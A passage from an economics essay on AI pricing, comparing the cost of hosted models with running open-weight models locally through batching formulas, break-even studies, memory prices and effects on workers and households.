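The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen rapidly. Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. That price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a more than 280-fold drop. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), the research group Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and level of ability.

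The best models have become cheaper too, though more slowly. In August 2025, Anthropic charged $15 per million tokens of input and $75 per million tokens of output for Claude Opus 4.1. It now charges 73% less, $4 and $20, for Opus 5.5, a newer model in the same line. But its Fable 5.1 model costs more, at $10 and $50.

Amazon's results also suggest falling prices. Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, while the largest American companies spent nearly 7 times as much on the service. If other customers' spending grew at the same rate, the average price per token fell by almost 60%. Some of that drop could come from customers choosing smaller models.

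Developers give up revenue when they cut prices. According to Nolan, Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is only 3% of what it would otherwise have earned in the third quarter, and its revenue still grew by 47% because customers used its models much more.

Customers' bills can rise even as the price per token falls, because an AI agent may call a model many times to complete one task. If the price falls by three-quarters but the agent uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs 2.5 times as much. The customer may still gain if the agent does more or better work.

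These price cuts suggest that developers do not yet have a strong hold on their customers. They are weaker evidence about the future, because investors are still paying for much of the industry's expansion. If that money ran out and several developers closed, the survivors could stop cutting prices or raise them.

### Competition from open-weight models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on suitable hardware. Many cloud companies can offer the same model, so competition pushes its price toward the cost of running it. This limits what other developers can charge for models of similar quality.

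In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that its open-weight model solved 79.8% of problems from a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60, about 27 times as much. The comparison covers only one kind of task, and both models are now old.

Newer open-weight models continue to compete with proprietary ones. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American companies such as Fireworks now run it for customers on servers in the United States. The coding company Cursor built one of its own models on an earlier version of Kimi, so it can control more of its costs and pay less to developers such as Anthropic.

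Developers can still charge much more for a closed model if it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a closed model reviews a contract for $1 and makes a serious mistake 2% of the time, while an open-weight model costs $0.10 and makes one 5% of the time. If a mistake costs a law firm $100 to fix, the closed model saves the firm an average of $3 per contract, well above the extra $0.90 it costs. If the task is sorting email and a mistake costs $1, the closed model saves only 3 cents. Developers of closed models can therefore charge the most for work where mistakes are expensive, but only while their models make fewer mistakes than open-weight ones.

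### When a country imports its AI

The economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025) that the effect of AI on a country depends on the market power of the companies that supply it. The price these companies charge matters most for countries that import AI, because the profits go abroad.

In the earlier example, replacing a clerk with AI for $47,000 left the economy $2,000 poorer. Now suppose the AI comes from a foreign company that can supply it for $5,000 but still charges $47,000. The clerk's country is again $2,000 poorer, while the supplier makes a $42,000 profit. If competition had forced the price down to $5,000, the country would have gained $40,000.

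Falling AI prices matter more to a country without its own AI developers. Such a country cannot easily tax foreign suppliers' profits to compensate clerks whose work is automated.

Even the United States sends some of its AI spending abroad. Roytburg reports that its net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in mid-2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. Foreign suppliers do not keep all of this money, because the price of an imported server can include NVIDIA's profit on the chips inside.

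### Suppliers' shareholders and customers' shareholders

The owners of companies that use AI can gain much more from it than the owners of companies that supply it. The hypothetical accounting firm paid $10,000 for the AI service and saved $90,000 after that expense. If the firm's fees and its accountants' pay stay the same, its owners receive all $90,000, while the supplier must cover its own costs from the $10,000. Spending on AI is therefore a poor measure of how much owners have gained from it.

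High profits among AI suppliers are poor evidence that their customers are gaining. NVIDIA earns the same amount from a chip whether the AI running on it saves an accounting firm $90,000 or nothing.

National profit figures combine the profits of companies that sell AI equipment with those of companies that use AI. American companies' profits reached a record 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roytburg. NVIDIA now makes operating profits at a rate of about $310 billion a year, equal to roughly 1% of US GDP, though it earns some of that abroad. About half of the $310 billion is growth over the past year. Part of any recent increase in national profits may therefore come from selling AI equipment rather than from using AI to save on labor.

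Shareholders of a company that uses AI can end up worse off. If every accounting firm in town buys the service and competition cuts each firm's fees by $95,000 a year, each firm's owners lose $5,000 a year. Canceling the service wouldn't help a firm, because it would have to pay its clerks while still charging the lower fees.

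## Why large data centers can run AI more cheaply than local machines

Running an open-weight model on one's own computer, known as local deployment, often costs more per answer than renting a share of a data center. This is mainly because a data center chip can answer hundreds of people in about the time it takes to answer one. People who run a model locally pay nothing to an AI developer or a cloud provider, but the higher cost per answer makes it harder for customers to avoid adding to those suppliers' profits.

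### How a machine produces each token

A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training. Running the model to produce answers, called inference, consists mostly of multiplying by these numbers. The model writes one token at a time. For each token, the machine moves the parameters from memory to the part of the chip that does arithmetic, then does the multiplications. Because each token depends on the one before it, the machine has to repeat both steps every time, so a 500-token answer takes 500 rounds.

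Reading the model's parameters from memory is the slow part. According to *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), NVIDIA's H100, a common data center chip, can read 3.3 trillion bytes a second from memory (its memory bandwidth) and do 2 quadrillion simple arithmetic operations a second. If it runs a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters, reading them takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, takes 0.07 milliseconds. With one user, the arithmetic part of the chip is idle more than 99% of the time.

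A second user's request needs the same parameters, so the chip can read them once and use them for both. The number of requests a machine processes together in one step is the batch size. Erdil's simplest formulas are

memory time = size of parameters ÷ memory bandwidth

compute time = batch size × operations per token ÷ operations per second

step time = the larger of memory time and compute time

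cost per token = step time × rental price per second ÷ batch size

The chip can read the next parameters while it computes with the previous ones, so the step takes only as long as the slower of the two processes. The table applies these formulas to the 70-billion-parameter model, using Erdil's assumption that renting an H100 costs $2 an hour.

| Batch size | Memory time | Compute time | Cost per million tokens |
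|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 0.07 ms | $11.78 |
| 10 | 21 ms | 0.7 ms | $1.18 |
| 100 | 21 ms | 7 ms | $0.12 |
| 300 | 21 ms | 21 ms | $0.04 |
| 1,000 | 21 ms | 70 ms | $0.04 |

Processing more users' requests together lowers the cost per user until the batch size reaches about 300, where the computation takes as long as reading the model's weights from memory. Beyond that, each extra user adds as much work as the last one, so responses take longer and the cost per user stops falling.

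These are ideal figures. Erdil's full model adds the time chips spend communicating with each other and assumes that customers will pay extra for speed. In that model, running Meta's Llama 3 70B, an AI model of this size, costs $0.27 per million tokens with a batch size of 136 spread over seven chips. That is seven times the ideal cost but still far below the cost of serving one person at a time.

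Dwarkesh's *Reiner Pope*, a lecture from April 2026, uses nearly the same formulas. Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX and used to work on AI chips at Google, says the break-even figure of about 300 has stayed fairly stable over several generations of chips. He compares batches to trains that leave every 20 milliseconds, full or not. A request waits up to 20 milliseconds for the next batch and another 20 for its token, a delay a person would hardly notice.

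Some customers pay more for smaller batches. Dwarkesh mentions coding services that charge six times the normal price for answers at 2.5 times the speed, and Pope attributes this mainly to batch size.

### Why sparse models need much larger batches

The 70-billion-parameter model is dense, so it uses every parameter for every token. Sparse models divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's own description of its model, V4.1-Flash has 552 billion main parameters but uses only 16 billion for each token it generates. Each layer sends a token to 6 of 384 experts, plus one that every token uses.

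This design suits a single user, whose machine has to read only 16 billion parameters per token. But different users' tokens usually need different experts, so a batch needs many more of them. Erdil estimates how many parameters the machine reads by assuming that tokens choose experts at random:

parameters read = common parameters + expert parameters × (1 − (1 − 1/s)^b)

where b is the batch size and s is the number of experts divided by the number each token uses, here 64. DeepSeek's counts imply about 7.5 billion common parameters, which every token uses, and 544.5 billion expert parameters. The last column of the table shows how far the cost per token falls, compared with serving one user.

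| Batch size | Parameters read per step | Parameters read per token | Reduction in cost per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 billion | 16 billion | none |
| 8 | 72 billion | 9.0 billion | 1.8-fold |
| 32 | 223 billion | 7.0 billion | 2.3-fold |
| 256 | 542 billion | 2.1 billion | 7.6-fold |
| 1,000 | 552 billion | 0.55 billion | 29-fold |
| 10,350 | 552 billion | 0.05 billion | 300-fold |

If 32 people in an office shared a machine, the cost per person would fall 32-fold for a dense model but only 2.3-fold for V4.1-Flash, because each additional person's requests mostly use experts that the others' requests don't. The numbers depend on the model. *XShare* (2026) reports that a batch of 32 used 62% of a sparse model's experts and a batch of 64 used 95%, while the formula gives 40% and 63% for V4.1-Flash.

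Once a batch is large enough to use every expert, further users add no more reading. Pope therefore calculates the batch size at which the saving stops as

efficient batch size = 300 × (total parameters ÷ parameters used per token)

He uses a ratio of 8 for DeepSeek's models, which gives 2,400, but the true ratios are higher. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, a ratio of 18. The ratio for V4.1-Flash is 34.5, which gives the 10,350 in the table's last row.

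### Checking the thousandfold claim

Pope says that serving people one at a time can cost "a thousand times" as much as serving them in a large batch. That estimate is too high according to these formulas, because it includes the cost of reading all of a model's parameters for a single user. A large batch does require reading them all, but a sparse model serving one person reads only some of them at each step.

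For V4.1-Flash, batching can reduce the cost per token by at most about 300-fold, not the 10,350-fold that his version would imply. A lone user's machine reads 16 billion parameters for each token, while in the most efficient batch, each token takes only the time needed to do arithmetic with 16 billion parameters. Reading a parameter takes about 300 times as long as using it once, so the same limit applies whether the model is sparse or dense.

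Real systems save a lot, but far less than a thousandfold. In tests of a sparse model, *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) found that total output on the same hardware rose about 20-fold as the number of simultaneous requests grew from 2 to 512. Going from 512 to 768 added less than 1%.

### Each user's context takes up its own space

Before it writes the next token, a model looks back over the conversation so far. To avoid processing the whole conversation again each time, the machine stores a set of intermediate results for every earlier token. Users have different conversations, so the machine needs a separate store for each of them. Pope adds this to the memory time:

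memory time = (size of parameters + batch size × context length × bytes stored per token) ÷ memory bandwidth

The context length is the number of tokens in the conversation, including any documents the user supplied. Doubling the batch size doubles the second term, so batching does not reduce that term per user.

This can matter a great deal in long conversations. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, so a context of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, takes up 7 gigabytes. If each parameter is stored in one byte, a machine with one user reads 37 gigabytes of parameters and 7 gigabytes of context for every new token. Users in a batch can share only the parameter reads, so even an enormous batch lowers the cost per token at most about 6-fold. With a context of 10,000 tokens, the limit is 54-fold.

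Newer models have weakened this limit. V4.1-Flash keeps 890 bytes per token in its fastest memory, about 1/79 as much as V3, and processes only some of the earlier tokens. Lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the arithmetic per token by only a quarter. The memory savings help data centers more than home users because they leave room for bigger batches.

Users can share stored results when their conversations begin with exactly the same text, such as a company's standard instructions. DeepSeek keeps these results for at least 72 hours.

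### How a local machine can batch its own work

A single user's prompt can also fill a batch, because the machine receives the whole prompt at once and can process many of its tokens with each read of the parameters. Ollama's *NVIDIA DGX Spark performance* shows how much this helps on NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for running AI. With gpt-oss 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the computer processed 1,169 prompt tokens a second but generated only 41. Local machines are therefore at less of a disadvantage when summarizing a long contract than when drafting one.

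A person who runs several AI agents at once can also batch the agents' requests. The research group LMSYS (2025) tested the DGX Spark with batch sizes up to 32.

Another method is speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. Erdil estimates that this makes Llama 3 70B about 66% faster at the same cost per token. *MoE-Spec* (2026) explains that sparse models gain less because the guessed tokens need different experts, so the machine has to read more parameters to check them. Data centers can also use speculative decoding, so it doesn't necessarily eliminate their cost advantage over local machines.

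### What an idle computer costs

Utilization is the fraction of its available time or capacity that hardware spends on useful work. A computer costs the same to buy whether it works all day or sits on a desk, so its cost per token depends heavily on how much its owner uses it:

cost per token = purchase price ÷ (tokens per second × seconds of use over its life)

NVIDIA's DGX Spark computer originally cost $3,999. Over four years, at 20 tokens a second, that price works out to $38 per million tokens if the owner uses the computer for an hour a day, and $1.58 if it runs constantly. The price has since risen to $6,995 for the version with 128 gigabytes of memory, and a version with 64 gigabytes costs $4,999 (Funk, 2026, *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*).

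The table shows the cost per million tokens on the $6,995 version for one user, excluding electricity. The speed for gpt-oss comes from Ollama, and the speed for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the predecessor of V4.1-Flash, comes from noze's company blog post *Local inference on DGX Spark*. The speed for Llama 3 70B is the maximum that the computer's memory bandwidth of 273 gigabytes a second allows if each parameter takes up half a byte.

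| Model | Tokens per second | One hour a day | Eight hours a day | Nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 41 | $32 | $4.04 | $1.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26 | $51 | $6.39 | $2.13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.8 | $170 | $21.31 | $7.10 |

Erdil reports that in 2024 the cloud company Fireworks offered Llama 3 70B for about $0.90 per million tokens. Running it on the DGX Spark costs about eight times as much even if the computer runs constantly, and about 190 times as much if it runs an hour a day. This example is unfavorable to the DGX Spark because Llama is a dense model, so the computer has to read all 70 billion parameters for every token.

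Sparse models narrow the cost gap. A hosted service for DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have to charge less than $2.13 per million output tokens to undercut a DGX Spark that runs nonstop, but it could charge up to $51 and still undercut one that runs for an hour a day. The $51 figure is more than twice what Anthropic charges for output from Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model. These thresholds are rough because they leave out the cost of processing prompts. Break-even studies that measure whole workloads are a better guide for a particular user.

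Someone who already owns a suitable computer pays only for electricity to run AI on it. If the computer draws 200 watts and generates 26 tokens a second, and electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, a million tokens cost about 38 cents. So while buying a machine mainly to run AI for an hour a day is expensive, using one already bought for video editing may not be.

Data centers have idle time too, because they need enough chips for their busiest hours. But they can even out demand by serving several time zones and saving less urgent work for the night. If a data center keeps its chips busy 12 hours a day and a home user keeps a computer busy for one, the data center uses its hardware 12 times as much. This advantage multiplies the one from batching, so if batching cuts costs 20-fold, the two together cut them 240-fold.

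### Memory capacity

A machine also needs enough memory to hold the model. V4.1-Flash uses only 16 billion parameters for a given token, but it might need any of the 552 billion for the next one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the previous generation stored its experts' parameters at half a byte each. At that size, V4.1-Flash's main parameters would take up 276 gigabytes, more than two DGX Sparks can hold. The model also has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables.

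V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, which would take up 142 gigabytes at half a byte each. A user has to compress the model further to run it on one 128-gigabyte DGX Spark, and that compression can make its answers worse. The home user may therefore be paying more per token for a slightly weaker version of the hosted model.

The alternative is to keep some experts in slower memory or on a disk. *KEEP* (2026) describes software that does this. The software tracks which experts the model uses most while processing the prompt, then limits the model to those experts while it generates the answer. This makes generation faster because the machine doesn't have to keep fetching other experts from the disk, but the model loses access to experts it might otherwise have used.

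Data centers need far less memory per user because thousands of people share one copy of the model. If 10,000 people each have a context of 100,000 tokens, V4.1-Flash's stored contexts take up 890 gigabytes and its main parameters another 276. That comes to about 117 megabytes per person. Someone running the model at home would need at least 276 gigabytes, about 2,400 times as much.

The memory shortage makes this difference expensive. *Le DGX Spark descend à 64 Go* (Gavois, 2026) attributes the shortage largely to NVIDIA's demand for the fast memory in its most powerful chips. The growth of data centers has therefore helped raise the price of local machines, the main alternative to them.

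### Chips, power and cooling

Data center chips are much faster than home computers, but they also cost much more. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour and has 3.3 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth costs about $0.61 an hour for each terabyte per second. On the same measure, a DGX Spark that runs nonstop for four years costs $0.73 an hour at today's price and would have cost $0.42 at its original price. The H100's rent also covers electricity, cooling and the owner's profit. For a single user who could keep either machine busy, the data center chip would therefore have little or no cost advantage in reading a model's parameters. The data center chip is much cheaper per token mainly when each read can serve many users.

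Specialized equipment matters more for models that need several chips. When a model's experts are spread across chips, each token's data has to travel to the chips holding the experts it needs. Erdil notes that each H100 can receive 450 gigabytes a second from other chips in the same server. The DGX Spark's network connection carries 25 gigabytes a second, an eighteenth as much. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell racks each connect 72 chips to one another. Pope says connections between racks are about eight times slower, so operators try to keep each layer of a sparse model within one rack.

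Large operators, unlike a firm with one server, can also assign different machines to different jobs. DeepSeek uses separate groups of machines to process images, read prompts and write answers, and can expand each group independently.

Buying electricity in bulk saves relatively little. The home computer in the example above used about 2.1 kilowatt-hours per million tokens. If a data center pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 18, the lower price would save 21 cents per million tokens. By comparison, the home computer itself costs $2.13 per million tokens even when it runs constantly. Batching reduces the electricity bill further because users share the energy needed to read the parameters. A data center also has to pay to remove heat from thousands of tightly packed chips, while a desktop computer needs only a fan.

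### How large an efficient data center has to be

Pope's estimate suggests that the savings from batching run out long before a provider reaches Gemini's scale. A rack that serves 2,000 conversations at once and completes about 64 steps a second produces about 128,000 tokens a second. Pope recalls that Google reported hundreds of millions of tokens a second for its Gemini models in 2025, so he puts one efficient rack at about a thousandth of Gemini's traffic. If the cost per token instead kept falling as a provider grew, the largest one could eventually undercut everyone else.

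Both numbers are rough, because Pope was quoting Gemini's traffic from memory and calculated his batch size by assuming that a model has only about eight times as many parameters as it uses per token. With V4.1-Flash's ratio, the rack would need 10,350 simultaneous conversations and produce about 660,000 tokens a second, which is still less than a hundredth of Gemini's traffic.

Many companies could reach this size. If each customer has the model generate text for an hour a day, and demand is spread evenly, 10,350 simultaneous conversations require about 250,000 customers. Pope's smaller batch requires 48,000. A large employer could fill that smaller batch on its own servers with 2,000 AI agents working around the clock.

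The required size may grow, however. Pope points out that a provider with more users can afford to run a sparser model, which needs less arithmetic per token. In an older study he cites, a model with 64 experts that used 370 million parameters per token performed as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion. Sparsity saves money only if the provider has enough users to share the cost of reading all the extra parameters. DeepSeek's models have become sparser. V3 has 18 times as many parameters as it uses per token, and V4.1-Flash has 34.5 times as many.

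A provider also needs a separate batch for each model, since users of different models can't share parameters. A company that offers 20 models with V4.1-Flash's ratio would need about 200,000 simultaneous conversations to run them all at the lowest cost. Small providers can avoid this by offering only a few popular models.

Batching therefore gives data centers a large advantage over home computers but gives the biggest data center company little advantage over a medium-sized one.

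## When running AI locally costs less

A data center can produce a token for less than an office machine can, but the hosted price may still be higher than the cost of running the office machine because it also has to cover profit, research and chips that sit idle outside busy hours. A buyer therefore compares the cost of owning a machine with the hosted price rather than the data center's costs.

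Suppose a data center spends $0.20 to produce a million tokens and charges $2. A firm that can produce them on its own server for $1 halves its bill, even though it spends five times as much per token as the data center. If competition then pushes the hosted price down to $0.50, using the server costs the firm twice as much as buying the tokens.

### How long a machine takes to pay for itself

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, compared buying hardware for nine open-weight models with paying for commercial ones through an API, a connection that lets software send requests to a hosted model. Their formula is

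break-even time = hardware price ÷ (monthly API bill − monthly electricity bill)

Replacing GPT-5 with a 32-billion-parameter model that runs on one $2,000 gaming graphics card saves enough to cover the price of the card in 2.3 months. Kimi K2 needs 16 data center chips costing $240,000, which take 69 months to pay off.

These figures are for hardware that runs at full speed throughout working hours, which is about 127 million tokens a month for the $2,000 card. Pan and colleagues expect a small business to use fewer than 10 million. At 10 million, the card takes about 29 months to pay for itself.

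The payoff time depends even more on which rented model the card is compared with. A firm satisfied with a 32-billion-parameter model could rent one instead of paying for GPT-5. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) reports that renting Qwen3-32B cost $0.52 per million tokens in May 2026. Compared with renting at that price, the card takes more than three years to pay off at full use and about 40 years at 10 million tokens a month.

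Pan and colleagues also count only the cost of graphics cards and electricity, leaving out staff and the rest of the computer. At the precision they assume, the model's parameters would fill all 32 gigabytes of the card's memory and leave no room for the user's conversation, so the owner would have to compress the model further.

### A server that one developer cannot fill

Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, studied a developer's work at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. For 28 days, he used a coding agent that ran Claude Opus through Anthropic's API. For the next 28 days, he used one that ran GLM-5.1 and then GLM-5.2, open-weight models from Z.ai, on the company's own hardware. Peng and colleagues priced that hardware at $16 an hour, the market rent for four NVIDIA B200 chips, the smallest set that can run GLM-5.2.

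| Cost over 28 days | Claude through the API | Dedicated server | Shared server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $8,785 | $10,752 | $2,560 |
| Power, support staff and space | none | $893 | $893 |
| Developer's time fixing errors | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total | $9,774 | $14,051 | $5,859 |

The dedicated price covers all 672 hours in the period. The shared price covers 160 hours, a standard working month, although the agents ran day and night. The shared price is fair only if colleagues use and pay for most of the other 512 hours.

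Developers could probably share a server, because one developer left it almost idle. At the observed speed of 185 tokens a second, generating all 5.1 million output tokens would take under eight hours, plus time to read prompts. On the study's figures, if two such developers split the server, the total cost per developer would be about $8,700, already less than with the API.

Claude cost $0.57 per million tokens and the shared server cost $2.83, but the API bill was larger because the Claude agent processed 17 times as many tokens to produce a similar amount of code. Claude's price per token was low because Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for text it has recently processed, which made up 99.3% of the prompts.

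In a country with higher wages, the shared server could lose its cost advantage because of the extra repairs. With the local models, 75% of code changes were repairs, compared with 46% with Claude. Peng and colleagues assume that each repair takes 15 minutes and that a developer costs $35 an hour. The local setup required about 40 extra hours of repairs, so the shared server would no longer be cheaper if a developer cost more than about $132 an hour, as some senior American programmers do. It would also no longer be cheaper with a 45% discount on the API bill, and Claude Opus 5.5's list prices are already 20% below those in the study.

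These results all come from one developer, who was also the study's first author. The two periods involved different tasks and different agent software, so the model may not have caused all the extra repairs.

### Savings of 2 to 26 times

Wani and colleagues at Lenovo, which sells servers, ran six open-weight models on a server with eight NVIDIA B300 chips. They estimate that the server costs $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance. They divided its cost per second by the number of tokens it generated per second to get the owner's cost per token. The last column of the table is that cost divided by the hosted price, which shows how busy the server must be to break even.

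| Model | Hosted price per million tokens | Owner's cost at full use | Reported saving | Utilization needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | $3.60 | $0.142 | 25.6-fold | 4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $3.60 | $0.181 | 20-fold | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | $2.15 | $0.162 | 13.6-fold | 8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.30 | $0.067 | 4.5-fold | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | $0.52 | $0.196 | 2.8-fold | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.37 | $0.192 | 2-fold | 52% |

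Most of the variation in savings comes from what hosts charge. Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-32B cost almost the same to run, but hosts charge seven times as much for one as for the other. Competition among hosts could shrink the larger savings without any change in the hardware.

Even 4% utilization of this server means generating about 150 million tokens a day, more than 800 times what the local agent at Pegatron generated, though processing agents' long prompts also takes up server time. Wani and colleagues warn that hosted models may be cheaper for organizations with low or irregular demand.

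The listed operating costs don't include staff. One engineer at $150,000 a year would add $750,000 over five years and raise the owner's cost by 74%. Gemma 4 31B would then cost $0.33 per million tokens on a server that was never idle, slightly less than the hosted price of $0.37.

*Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It estimates that one rented chip running continuously would have to produce 3.7 billion tokens a month to match a hosted price of $0.60 per million, but the chip produced only 288 million. That is roughly 155 tokens a second while it was busy, compared with more than 4,000 for each of Lenovo's chips. Different chips and models explain some of this gap, but much of it probably comes from how many requests each chip handled at once.

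Organizations that make enough requests can save a great deal by running AI on their own hardware. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that a heavily used conversational assistant would cost about $6 million a year through a commercial API and $200,000 on the operator's own hardware. The lower figure excludes the cost of engineers, but ten of them at $200,000 each would raise it to only $2.2 million.

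### Laptops, office servers and shared facilities

For one person, the alternative to a local machine is usually a subscription. Ackerman (2026), in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, puts subscriptions at $20 to $200 a month and says the best computers for local AI have 128 gigabytes of memory. Digital Matters' *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026) reports that one of these, the Framework Desktop, was listed at $3,449 in October. That would pay for 14 years of the $20 subscription or 17 months of the $200 one. But people who pay $200 a month often want the strongest models, which a desktop computer can't run. Running a small model on a laptop the person already owns would be far cheaper.

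A small firm often doesn't use AI enough to make buying its own hardware worthwhile. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculates that a computer with one high-end gaming graphics card takes 8,772 days, or about 24 years, to pay for itself at a million tokens a day. At 30 million tokens a day, it takes less than ten months.

A cooperative or public facility could combine the demand of many small users. Suppose 20 accounting firms share a server that costs $10,752 every four weeks and pay a part-time engineer $5,000 to look after it. Each firm pays about $788 every four weeks. Accountants are all busiest just before the tax deadline, so the server might be overloaded in April and idle in August. A group that also included schools, clinics and translators would use it more evenly.

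Pegatron's shared server is the closest evidence that a cooperative could make this work, but one company owned that server and could tell its departments to use it. A cooperative would have to persuade its members to commit to years of payments while the price of hosted models was falling. Its server would also have to cost less than renting the same open-weight model from a cloud company.

### How far local models lag behind the best

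Hosted services can offer models that nobody else is allowed to run. Epoch AI combined many tests into one score to measure how far open-weight models lag behind these. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it looked for the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The time between the two dates averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher.

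The true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't prepare for, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. The online analysis *How far behind are open models?* concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Most of the best open-weight models are also too big for a home computer. GLM-5.2's compressed parameters take up about 465 gigabytes. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for one gaming graphics card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier, but added that the lag in real use might be longer. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicts that a card with 32 gigabytes of memory will match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Hosted models will also have improved by then.

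The lag matters most for work that only the newest models can do, because a local machine isn't an alternative there at any price.

### Memory prices in 2026

The memory shortage has pushed up the price of machines that run AI locally this year. In February, TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) predicted that contract prices for DRAM, the main memory in computers, would rise by 90% to 95% in a single quarter. The Framework Desktop with 128 gigabytes of memory now costs 73% more than the $1,999 announced in February 2025. If a buyer's monthly savings stay the same, the machine takes 73% longer to pay for itself.

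Waiting for cheaper memory may not help soon, because TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise another 10% to 15% this quarter and then more slowly through 2027 (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026).

Data centers pay for memory too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory accounts for 47% of large cloud providers' capital spending this year. So far, the providers have not passed on enough of this cost to stop hosted prices from falling. If they do, local machines will look like a better deal.

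### Reasons to pay more for local AI

Some users will pay more to keep their data private. Pegatron's developer had to send the company's source code to an outside firm when using a hosted model, while the local server kept it on the company's network. Pan and colleagues expect similar concerns to matter in health care and finance. If a law firm believes that using a host adds a 0.5% annual chance of a $1 million data breach, avoiding that risk is worth $5,000 a year. But a small firm's server may be less secure than a professional host's, and some hosts promise not to keep customers' data.

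Either option can be more reliable. A local machine works without an internet connection, and its owner isn't subject to a supplier's usage limits. But if a firm's only server fails, its staff have no AI until someone repairs it, and keeping a spare would double the hardware cost.

Owning a machine also makes a firm less dependent on its AI supplier, which might raise prices or retire a model the firm relies on. A downloaded model stays available and doesn't change. Even a firm that prefers a hosted model can gain from having a local one ready, because it can credibly threaten to switch. If the local model can do the job for $3,000 a month, the supplier can't charge much more than that unless its own model is better.

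### What owning the machine does for workers

Running AI locally can save a customer the supplier's profit margin, but it doesn't restore the wages of workers the AI replaced. The hypothetical accounting firm pays $10,000 a year for the AI that replaced its two clerks. If the firm bought a server and cut this cost to $4,000, the $6,000 saved would go to its owners, its accountants or its clients. The clerks would find it even harder to compete for their old work, because the AI would cost $2,000 a year for each clerk it replaced instead of $5,000.

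Owning machines themselves would not help the clerks much. One of them took a new job that pays $5,000 a year less. If she replaced a $20-a-month subscription with a model on a laptop she already owned, she would save at most $240 a year, about 5% of the pay she lost.

Self-employed workers have more to gain because they keep what they earn with the machine. Suppose a translator completes ten jobs a month at $300 each, and AI lets her do thirty. If prices stayed the same and she could find the clients, her income would triple to $9,000. But other translators can buy the same machine, and competition might push the price down to $100 a job. She would then need all thirty jobs to earn her original $3,000. Running AI on her own machine instead of paying for a $200 monthly subscription would save her up to $200 a month, but it would not protect her from the lower price.

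A worker who uses a cheap hosted model has most of the same opportunities as one who owns a local model, including the chance to leave an employer and work for herself. Owning a local model matters more if suppliers later raise their prices or restrict what customers can do with hosted ones.

Part of the price of a machine bought to run AI locally still becomes profit for suppliers such as NVIDIA and the makers of memory chips.

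## Whether AI gives ordinary people affordable expert services

People may gain from AI as customers even if they gain nothing from it as workers. Most people can't afford a lawyer, a financial adviser or a private tutor every time they could use one. If AI offers similar help for a few dollars, living standards could rise even while profits grow faster than pay. That depends on how much households would pay for such help and whether it is good enough to act on.

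### What an 80% price cut saves a household

A household that spends its whole income of $50,000 a year might spend 5% of it ($2,500) on services such as tax preparation, legal work and tutoring. If the price of these services falls 80%, the same help costs $500, and the household's living costs fall by $2,000, or 4%. It could then take a 4% pay cut and still buy everything it bought before. If its pay doesn't change, it can buy about 4.2% more than before (1 ÷ 0.96), even if profits have risen by much more.

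Both assumptions are generous. The clerk in the earlier example spent 2% of her budget on such services and their price only halved, so she saved 1%. Fees may also fall much less than the price of AI, because they cover a professional's rent, insurance and time spent checking the work.

The saving also depends on who pays for the service now. The table compares households that differ only in who pays or in how much of the price cut reaches them.

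| Situation | Yearly cost before | Yearly cost after | Saving as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household pays the full price | $2,500 | $500 | 4% |
| Sellers keep half of the price cut | $2,500 | $1,500 | 2% |
| Insurer pays 80% of each bill | $500 | $100 | 0.8% |
| Household goes without the services | $0 | $0 | 0% |

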